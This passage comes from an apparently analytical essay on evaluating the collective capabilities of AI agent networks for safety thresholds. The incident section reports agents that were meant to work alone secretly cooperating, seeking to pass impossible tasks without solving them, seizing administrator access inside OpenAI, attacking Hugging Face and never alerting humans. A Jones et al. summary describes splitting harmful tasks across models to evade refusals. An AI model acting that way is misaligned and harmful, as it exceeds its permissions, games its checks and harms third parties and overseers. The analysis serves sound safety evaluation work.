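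**Copies that never communicate.** Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their behavior can be correlated even if they never communicate. A purely statistical test might mistake this correlation for interaction. Their combined capability depends on whether something collects their work. In the earlier programming example, repeated attempts helped only because the network could recognize a correct answer. The program that checks the answers makes the separate copies into a system. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it is still an open question how much copies of one model gain from working together.

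Agents can influence one another through shared files without sending direct messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers. Each agent works from local information and sees only part of the overall task, and agents that edit the same resources at once can overwrite one another's work. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated communicated through shared infrastructure. A graph of direct messages would show agents linked only by shared files as isolated points.

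If the graph leaves out a file that agents share, the evaluator can add the file as a component or draw a link between each agent that writes to it and each one that later reads it. These links can exaggerate how connected the agents are. If 100 agents all read and write one file, they form 4,950 pairs, although most of them may ignore what the others wrote. A better test is to freeze the file's contents and see whether the agents' results get worse.

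*Diagon* (2026) is a testbed for a labor market in which contractor agents choose and pay worker agents. The tasks come from a pool of 234, and each contractor covers the worker's costs plus the overhead of bidding, selecting, evaluating and paying. A coalition in such a market may last for only one job. Its members may have no common owner or shared goal and form no stable cluster, yet still complete work together that none of them could do alone.

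When contractor agents hire workers through a matching service, the evaluator can start from one contractor and count as available whatever it can find and hire within the threshold's cost and time limits. The matching service is then part of the system. The limits also keep the boundary from spreading across the whole economy. A contractor with $50 and an hour can reach only a small part of the economy, but one with $5 million and a year could hire a company full of people, which would make the system trivially general unless the threshold limits human help.

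### Choosing a boundary for a purpose

The smallest coalition that can do the task is the best boundary for deciding whether a network has crossed a capability threshold, because it includes what the task requires, wherever that comes from. The evaluator should publish the list of components with the result, including any roles filled by people and anything treated as background. Since nobody can test every coalition, evaluators can start with dense clusters in the network's graph, provided the graph includes shared files and payments as well as messages.

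Near-decomposability is more useful for containment, because it shows where an operator could isolate part of a network by cutting a few connections. Group agency helps in assessing propensity, since a network that acts as one agent may respond to a new incentive or restriction in ways its members' separate aims wouldn't suggest. Ownership determines whom an evaluator can ask for logs and who has authority to shut agents down. If a coalition includes agents from three companies, the evaluator will probably need permission from all three before testing it as a whole.

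## Why tests of single models can miss what a network can do

An evaluator who can't get permission to test a whole network will often have test results for some of the models in it. A high score for one model is fairly good evidence about the network, because that model can do the task for the network, but a low score is much harder to interpret.

### The steps of a single-model evaluation

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators write tasks that represent a kind of misuse, such as attacking a computer network, test a model on them, and work out which score corresponds to the capability threshold. If the model scores below it, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability and so needs no safeguards against that misuse. The paper calls this an "inability" safety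 case. The evaluators also choose a scaffold (the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools) and a budget for each attempt.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind with The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack tak 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts.

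A test of a single model covers only the skills, tools and permissions that the model and its scaffold provide. A network can have a wider range. If one agent can read a company's email and another can edit its code, testing them separately will miss anything that requires both kinds of access.

Another limitation is that a test task has to be solvable, so the evaluator puts whatever the model needs within its reach. Outside a test, the necessary facts may be scattered among agents that work for different people. One agent might know which supplier a company uses, while another knows that the supplier's software is out of date. The tests won't cover that combination unless the evaluator thinks of it.

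Tests can also limit a model to far fewer tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, than a network could use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 estimate by the institute that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Task length was measured by how long human experts take, and the estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If each of the 1,200 agents in METR's investigation had used only that many, together they would have used 3 billion. METR describes most of the transcripts it received as very long, often many millions of tokens each.

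A test with only a few attempts can easily miss a rare success. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, a test of ten attempts will find no successes about 60% of the time. A network that made 100 independent attempts in parallel would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. In hacking, an attacker can usually tell easily which attempts have worked.

Each attempt in a test normally starts from the beginning. If one attempt at The Last Ones stops after step 22, the next begins at step 1, whereas an agent in a network could leave notes that let another continue from step 23. How much this would help depends on where the attempts failed. The notes might not help if all seven failed attempts got stuck at the same step, but if they got stuck at different steps, the partial attempts might add up to a complete attack. An evaluator who kept the records could easily check this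 and publish the answer along with the average.

Thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability also concern what "a model" can do, so a group of models may exceed a threshold that each member falls below. Suppose the threshold is 60% of the tasks, three models each solve 40%, and every task goes to a model that can solve it, if there is one. The group would still score 40% if all three solved the same tasks, but could reach 100% if they solved mostly different ones. The models' separate scores would be the same in both cases.

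### Combinations of individually safe models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration that testing models one by one is inadequate. They considered an adversary who splits a harmful task into parts and gives each part to the model best suited to it. A strong, well-behaved model handles the parts that are difficult but harmless in themselves, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse harmful requests handles the easy but malicious parts. Such combinations produced vulnerable code, manipulative tweets and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone, even though the strong model never had to produce anything malicious.

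In this example, the weak model is safe because it lacks the ability, and the strong one because it would refuse. A test of the strong model with its safeguards switched off might well have revealed the ability. The result of Jones and colleagues therefore casts more doubt on tests of whether a model refuses than on tests of what it can do, unless the weak model contributes a skill that the strong one lacks.

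Better refusals are still a large part of the protection developers offer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations test attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Better refusals do little about subtasks that look harmless. OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, which could help if someone spreads a harmful task across many chats. But those safeguards wouldn't cover what the same person asks another company's model.

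Shah and colleagues would presumably classify such an attack as misuse, which their paper covers. But the tests they describe use the developer's own models, and an adversary can add models from any developer. They leave "structural risks" out of scope because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

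In the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, a human adversary planned and divided up the work. By 2026, agents had done this themselves in at least one case.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a single-model evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began cooperating and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR, which investigated the incident with an investigator from Redwood Research. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6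 Sol.

Agents seem to have turned to one another mainly when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The group grew quickly. Fifty-three agents had posted 1,188 messages three hours after the first one, on the evening of July 8, and 76 agents had posted 1,953 after six hours. Some of the later growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. On July 11, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, though some may have joined only briefly.

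A few agents did much of the organizing. About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and gave it a file of notes. This successor set hundreds of agents to work on several projects. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9, but only about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

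Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack slowed. All 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then. So many ordinary agents disappeared with them that nobody can tell how much losing the coordinators contributed to the slowdown.

Several advantages that a single-model test leaves out appear in the record. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for everyone, which gave hundreds of agents access. Agents also pooled observations. When some of their computing environments restarted without explanation, they first blamed a shortage of memory, then largely dropped that theory after agents with plenty of memory reported restarts too. Pooling didn't always lead to the truth, and at least one agent predicted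 the next restart from very little evidence and was wrong.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their run or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn from the result. An agent working alone can't benefit from such an experiment, because no other agent can use the result. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

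That conclusion is the judgment of people who read much of the evidence, not the result of a controlled comparison. The investigators couldn't give the same problems to a single agent running the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated that model. METR says it can't know how hard some of the milestones were without further experiments. It also had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found the general method they were looking for to pass their tasks.

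The thousands of ExploitGym agents that never used the board are not a fair comparison group, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to participate if they had harder tasks and more time to reason. A fair comparison would give separate agents the same tasks and the same total computation, with no way to communicate.

METR's investigation had other limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, focused on activity from July 7 to 13, and could publish non-public information only with OpenAI's agreement. It had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for that period, and agents had altered small parts of some transcripts. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the team's reading. METR warns that these AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was, an error that would favor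 METR's main conclusion about collective ability.

### How people noticed

OpenAI's account shows that its staff saw parts of the agents' cooperation weeks before they understood its importance.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages | Late in the month, an internal team saw some of this activity |
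| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to a shared internal service | An alert led responders to the message exchange, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| July 4–6 | Heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and replaced it |
| July 7–8 | Agents set up new message boards | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations |
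| July 11–13 | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | Some agents remained active at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| July 19–20 | Agents gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the attack a day later |

The alerts came from tools that monitored unusual network activity, outages and suspicious account use. None of them measured what the agents could do together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize in early July how significant the communication between agents was. Twelve days passed between the first message on the main board and the discovery that connected the agents to Hugging Face. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and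 none in which one did.

Removing the old messages on July 6 had little lasting effect. The agents that built the new board ran a model that had been in training while earlier boards existed, and OpenAI believes this training made them more likely to think of building one. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Testing that model in a clean environment would have understated what it could do, because it would not have had the earlier agents' work to use.

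### The case for testing one strong model

Detection may well be easier than all this suggests. If one strong model with a large budget can do a dangerous task, testing that model is enough to raise the alarm, and nobody needs to search through millions of coalitions.

Recent results support this argument. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network to date. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

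Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability.

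The test conditions favored the models in some ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes in a row also show only that the success rate is at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. Still, this is strong evidence of a dangerous ability in one model, and it was cheap to get. By contrast, METR's team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to study its network, which would pay for more than 2,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

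The results also suggest that a network's advantage over its members may not last. In July, hundreds of agents, nearly all running a model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into a real company. By November, a single newer model, Astra, could take over a well-defended simulated one. This doesn't show that one Astra can do as much as several hundred of the earlier agents, because the targets were different and the institute hasn't reported how a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would do on Zero Energy. If such a group succeeded where single agents had failed, that would show that testing GPT-5.6 Sol alone had underestimated what a network of such agents could do.

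### When a model's result limits what the network can do

Let C(m, a, b) be the set of tasks that model m can complete with access a, meaning its tools, permissions and information, and budget b. For a network whose members run models m₁ to mₙ,

C(network) ⊇ C(m₁, a₁, b₁) ∪ … ∪ C(mₙ, aₙ, bₙ)

This holds as long as the network can leave a task to one member without interference from the others. If a model passes a test, every such network that gives it the same access and budget can therefore do at least as well. If one member has already crossed a danger threshold, testing the whole network for that threshold would add little.

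A failed test sets a maximum only under a much stronger assumption. If m* is the strongest model in the network, the evaluator needs

C(network) ⊆ C(m*, a₁ ∪ … ∪ aₙ, b₁ + … + bₙ)

A test of the strongest model can stand in for a test of the network only if that model, given all the members' access and their whole budget, could do anything the network can do. This isn't guaranteed, but it is most plausible when the agents are copies of one model, the task has no deadline, and a single agent can keep good notes and start again after a mistake. The evaluator must also run the test with that access and budget, and with enough attempts to catch a rare success, so ten short attempts by an agent with one member's permissions are not enough.

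The assumption is weakest for a network of specialists, since the strongest model overall may lack a skill that a smaller one has. It can also fail when time is short. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy. That would be too slow against defenders who react within a day, but a group that divided the work might finish in time. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

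A developer can make a test of a single model capture more of what a network can do by letting the model start subagents. OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a small number of subagents through an official collaboration tool. A test that includes this tool measures a small network, although all the agents in it may share the same weaknesses.

The best single models still fail at some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. This doesn't show that a network of Astra agents would also fail the Elite challenges. These are the tasks to test a group on, because a success would reveal an ability that the single model's score didn't show.

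## Predicting a network's capability from its components

An evaluator who can't test a whole network can try to predict its capabilities from its members' test results. Simple formulas can do this in idealized cases, but the prediction depends heavily on how the agents divide the work and whether anything can check that work.

### One task, five predictions

Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chances multiply, so the agent completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a geometric decline with task length in nine models, though on synthetic tasks.

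Multiplying the steps' reliabilities also magnifies measurement errors. In a 20-step task, the agent succeeds 23% of the time if the true reliability of each step is 93%, and 54% of the time if it is 97%. An evaluator would need about 450 trials of a step to measure its reliability to within two percentage points.

Three agents could attempt each step and take a majority vote. The vote is right if at least two agents are, which happens with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is one agent's reliability. At p = 95% this is 99.3%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 86%.

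Or each of the three agents could attempt the whole task. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, called pass@n, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the success rate of a single attempt at the whole task. With p = 36% and n = 3, pass@3 is 74%.

| How the agents work | What checks the answers | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all 20 steps | Nothing | 36% |
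| Three agents each do the whole task, then vote | Nothing | 29%, if failed attempts all give the same wrong result |
| Three agents each do the whole task | A perfect check of the final result | 74% |
| Three agents vote on every step | Nothing | 86% |
| Three agents attempt every step | A perfect check of every step | 99.8% |

The agents are equally good in every row, and the last four rows use the same amount of work. For almost any threshold, therefore, an evaluator who knew only the 95% figure could not tell whether the network was above or below it.

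### What each formula assumes about checking

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that nobody catches a mistake. This can underestimate the network's success rate, since an agent that sees an error message may try the step again. Voting needs no checker, but it requires answers that can be compared, which rules out tasks like essay writing, where two correct answers would rarely match. The right answer also has to be more common than any wrong one.

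Pass@n predicts a network's success only if something can recognize a correct answer when one appears. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@n and the success rate when a real checker chooses the answer. This gap can be very large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) includes problems that a model solves in at most 1% of attempts. At 1%, 500 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, but a vote among them would probably choose a wrong one.

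If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts can raise the success rate only up to a limit, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability at most p/(p + (1 − p)f). In the earlier programming example, each attempt succeeded 30% of the time, and seven attempts were enough to cross a 90% threshold. If the program's tests also accepted one in ten wrong solutions, no number of attempts could raise reliability above about 81%.

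Pass@n also greatly overestimates success if p is an average over easy and hard tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open-weight models on benchmarks that included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A single agent solved 34.3% of the problems on average. From that figure, the formula predicts that 30 agents will almost always produce at least one correct answer, but they did so on only 54.4% of the problems, because many were too hard for a given model however often it tried. Voting achieved almost none of this gain, and five voters scored 34.1%. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably lowered all the scores, but the error in the formula would arise with any mixture of easy and hard tasks. Evaluators can avoid this error by calculating pass@n for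 each task and then taking the average.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting on every step can enable a weak model to complete a very long task. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved it with twenty disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

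MAKER made each move with new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model for its time. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next agent. For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of all the others. It threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from faulty reasoning. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system solved the puzzle without an error.

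If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a rule that requires a lead of k votes chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a p = 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task only slightly more than doubles the number of votes needed.

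The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each agent received a strategy that worked and a complete description of the position, and most of the steps were about equally easy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They tested whether models could carry out a plan and left finding one for later work. MAKER is therefore strong evidence that a model's failure on a long routine task doesn't limit what a network of such models can do. It is much weaker evidence about tasks like breaking into an unfamiliar computer network, where the attacker has to discover the steps.

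A few hard steps can also make the method fail. *LEAD* (2026) applied similar voting to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and found that the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on the hard steps. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

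### Copies that make the same mistakes

The voting calculations above treat the agents' errors as independent. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. With ρ = 0.3, 25 copies of a model count as about three voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the limit as 1/ρ, so even a million copies would count as only 3.3.

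Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, which makes ten copies about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent because their errors are often correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models used to grade answers were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

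If the copies' errors were correlated, the prediction for the 20-step task would be much too high. Suppose that on 30% of steps all the copies give the same answer, which is right 95% of the time, and that on the other steps they err independently, so that ρ = 0.3. With three votes per step, the copies would then complete the task 67% of the time instead of 86%. With 25 votes per step, they would complete it only 74% of the time.

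The correlation ρ depends on which questions are in the test. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more than expected simply because both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. An evaluator should therefore measure ρ on tasks like those in the threshold instead of reusing a value from a different test.

A small pilot may be enough to predict how varied a larger team's answers will be. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna used measurements on teams of up to five agents to predict the variety of answers from 30, with an average error of 12% or less. Letting agents see one another's answers made the answers more alike. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 agents produced the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers when they debated and about six when each reconsidered its own answer without seeing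 the others'. Mixing model families was the only change tested that got around this limit on variety. But variety doesn't guarantee a better result. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's later experiments, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

### The cost of working together

Agents that divide a task have to tell one another what they have done. Each message uses tokens, leaves out some of what the sender knew and may pass on a mistake. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 8 agents have 28 and 32 agents have 496. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications,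 so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

More agents can finish sooner, but only if they can work at the same time. If a share q of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from s agents to

1 / ((1 − q) + q/s)

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents on coding tasks. The speed-up was largest on the tasks that were easiest to split and almost zero on those whose steps had to be done in order. Even on the tasks that were easiest to split, the speed-up was generally below the limit.

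The law is useful when a threshold includes a time limit. If half of GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours of work on Zero Energy could run in parallel, eight agents could in theory finish within a day. If only 40% could, no number of agents would be enough, because the work that can't run in parallel would alone take more than 25 hours.

### An experiment with 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict from measurements when a team would do better than a single agent. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures.

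One architecture was a single agent. In the "independent" design, several agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" design, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results. In the "decentralized" design, the agents debated one another. The "hybrid" design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. All the designs had the same tools, prompts and total computation, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

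| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |
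| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% | −11% |

The changes averaged −0.3%, ranging from +80.8% for the centralized design on financial analysis to −70.0% for the independent design in Minecraft. A financial question is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Making an item in Minecraft may take only three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams that split up this work used much of their budget on messages about it.

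Kim and colleagues also reported that errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent design and 4.4-fold with a central orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, the increase was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The independent agents never voted, so the figures are not evidence against voting.

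Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that extra agents bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when their analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The single agent's score remains significant, which shows that teams do better on tasks that one agent already does well. Still, the 45% rule fitted 15 of the 16 cases they checked on two of the benchmarks. If the rule holds, a network adds most on tasks where its members score poorly, and testing the members is least informative on those tasks.

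These results may not apply to other designs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and read only a limited amount of it. The system's performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and the paper attributes the poor returns in earlier work to agents reading too much. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out another gap in the research, which had derived such scaling principles without a user taking part.

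### Why a good ranking can give a bad alarm

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it picked the best architecture 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But its cross-validated R² was only 0.373, so its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than if it had predicted the average success rate every time. An equation with just the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents did almost as well, with an R² of 0.360.

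Ranking designs is easier than predicting their scores because errors that shift every score equally don't change the order. Suppose the equation predicts 60%, 50% and 40% for three designs, but the task is harder than expected and they score 40%, 30% and 20%. The ranking is still correct, but if the threshold is 50%, the equation wrongly predicts that two of the designs will reach it.

Kim and colleagues' equation also predicted poorly when they applied it to three newer models on the web research benchmark. It predicted a 52% success rate for a single agent with any of the models, because all three had the same general ability score, but the actual rates were 45%, 36% and 34%. It also predicted that the hybrid design would be best each time, at 56%, but it scored between 39% and 44% and was never the best. An alarm set at a predicted success rate of 50% would have gone off falsely for six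 of the 15 combinations of model and design, and missed the only one that actually reached 50%. So the equation can get even the ranking of designs wrong when the models are stronger than those used to fit it, as the models in a newly dangerous network probably would be.

An evaluator can still use predictions to decide what to test first. If a network would fall well short of a threshold even with perfect checking, independent errors and no communication overhead, testing it is less urgent. But this calculation doesn't give an upper limit, because it assumes each agent's chance of completing a step stays the same. The credentials that one agent shared during the Hugging Face attack, for example, raised that chance for hundreds of others.

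## Testing the group against its members working apart

An evaluator who has permission to run a network can test it directly by giving a group of agents a set of tasks, then giving the same tasks to similar agents that work apart. The group's score shows whether it has reached a threshold, and the difference between the scores shows how much the agents gained by working together.

### Setting up the test

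The tasks should resemble those in the threshold and have answers that someone can check. Some should need skills or information from several members. For the agents that write financial reports, the evaluator might use new company filings whose figures an accountant has already worked out. The evaluator then assembles candidate coalitions, such as the four agents with and without Agent C, and varies the prompts, the time limit and which agents can message one another to bring out each coalition's best performance.

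The coalition with the highest score needs a second test on new tasks, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. If 20 coalitions each have a true success rate of 50% and each attempt 25 tasks, the top score will be nearly 70% on average.

For comparison, the evaluator runs agents with the same models, tools and instructions as the group but no way to communicate. Their budget should also match the group's, though it isn't obvious what counts as a match.

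### Why beating one agent proves little

A group of ten agents may use ten or more times as much computation as one agent. Ten separate attempts would also beat one on many tasks, even if the agents exchanged no messages.

This explains many of the gains reported for groups. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a model's single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the model could make several attempts. In one of the audited studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%. But a vote among the five debaters' first answers, written before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation than the debate.

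Newer models can show the same pattern. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings.

An evaluator can match the group and the separate agents on thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of separate attempts, or use of tools and checkers. Matching all six is rarely possible, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends choosing which to match before seeing any results. The choice matters. For example, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal numbers of thinking tokens, single agents did at least as well as teams on questions that require several reasoning steps.

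The token budgets don't have to be equal. Suppose a group uses a million tokens. If separate agents do just as well with 800,000, the group has gained nothing by communicating. If the group does better, the extra 200,000 tokens might be the reason, so the evaluator has to give the separate agents at least a million before crediting communication for the difference.

The group and the independent agents also need to be given the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared coordinating agents with independent ones in a search for software vulnerabilities. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the study, gives the figures. The coordinating group had 45 agents and found 266 vulnerabilities with about 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with about 6.5 million. In the parts of the software that both searched, they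 used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Overall, the group used only about a third as many, but about half its finds were in parts that the independent agents had no instructions to search.

### The equal-budget ladder

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a three-level test called the equal-budget ladder. They divide the number of tokens the group writes by the average number that one independent agent writes. The result, n, is how many independent agents could run on the group's token budget.

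1. At level one, the group is right more often than one agent.
2. At level two, it also beats a majority vote among n independent agents.
3. At level three, it also beats their pass@n, the chance that at least one of them is right.

A group has to pass the levels in order, each by a statistically significant margin. A group that doesn't clearly beat a single agent is at level zero.

The third level relies on a short proof. Suppose n agents answer a question separately and a rule, such as a vote, a judge or a perfect checker, chooses one of their answers. If all n answers are wrong, the chosen answer is wrong too, so no such rule can be right more often than pass@n. A group that scores higher must have produced correct answers that the separate agents didn't.

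Suppose one agent solves each task with probability 0.3, and a group's budget is enough to run four agents separately. Pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A vote among the four would be right between 22% and 45% of the time, depending on how often the wrong answers agree. A group that scores 70% does much better than the vote but hasn't reached level three, because a perfect checker choosing among the four separate answers would score 76%.

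A group that scores 80% may have reached level three. With 100 tasks, the standard error of its score would be four percentage points, the same as its lead over pass@4, so luck could easily explain the lead. A lead of that size would need about 385 tasks to be significant at the 2.5% level that He and colleagues use, even if the evaluator knew pass@4 exactly.

The ladder has some weaknesses. A single agent that works four times as long might exceed pass@4 without help, because it isn't limited to choosing among separate answers. The budget counts the tokens agents write but not those they read, which favors groups with long shared records. Multiple-choice questions can also make the third level too hard. If six agents guessed at random among three options, at least one would be right 91% of the time.

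### Results for shared and split information

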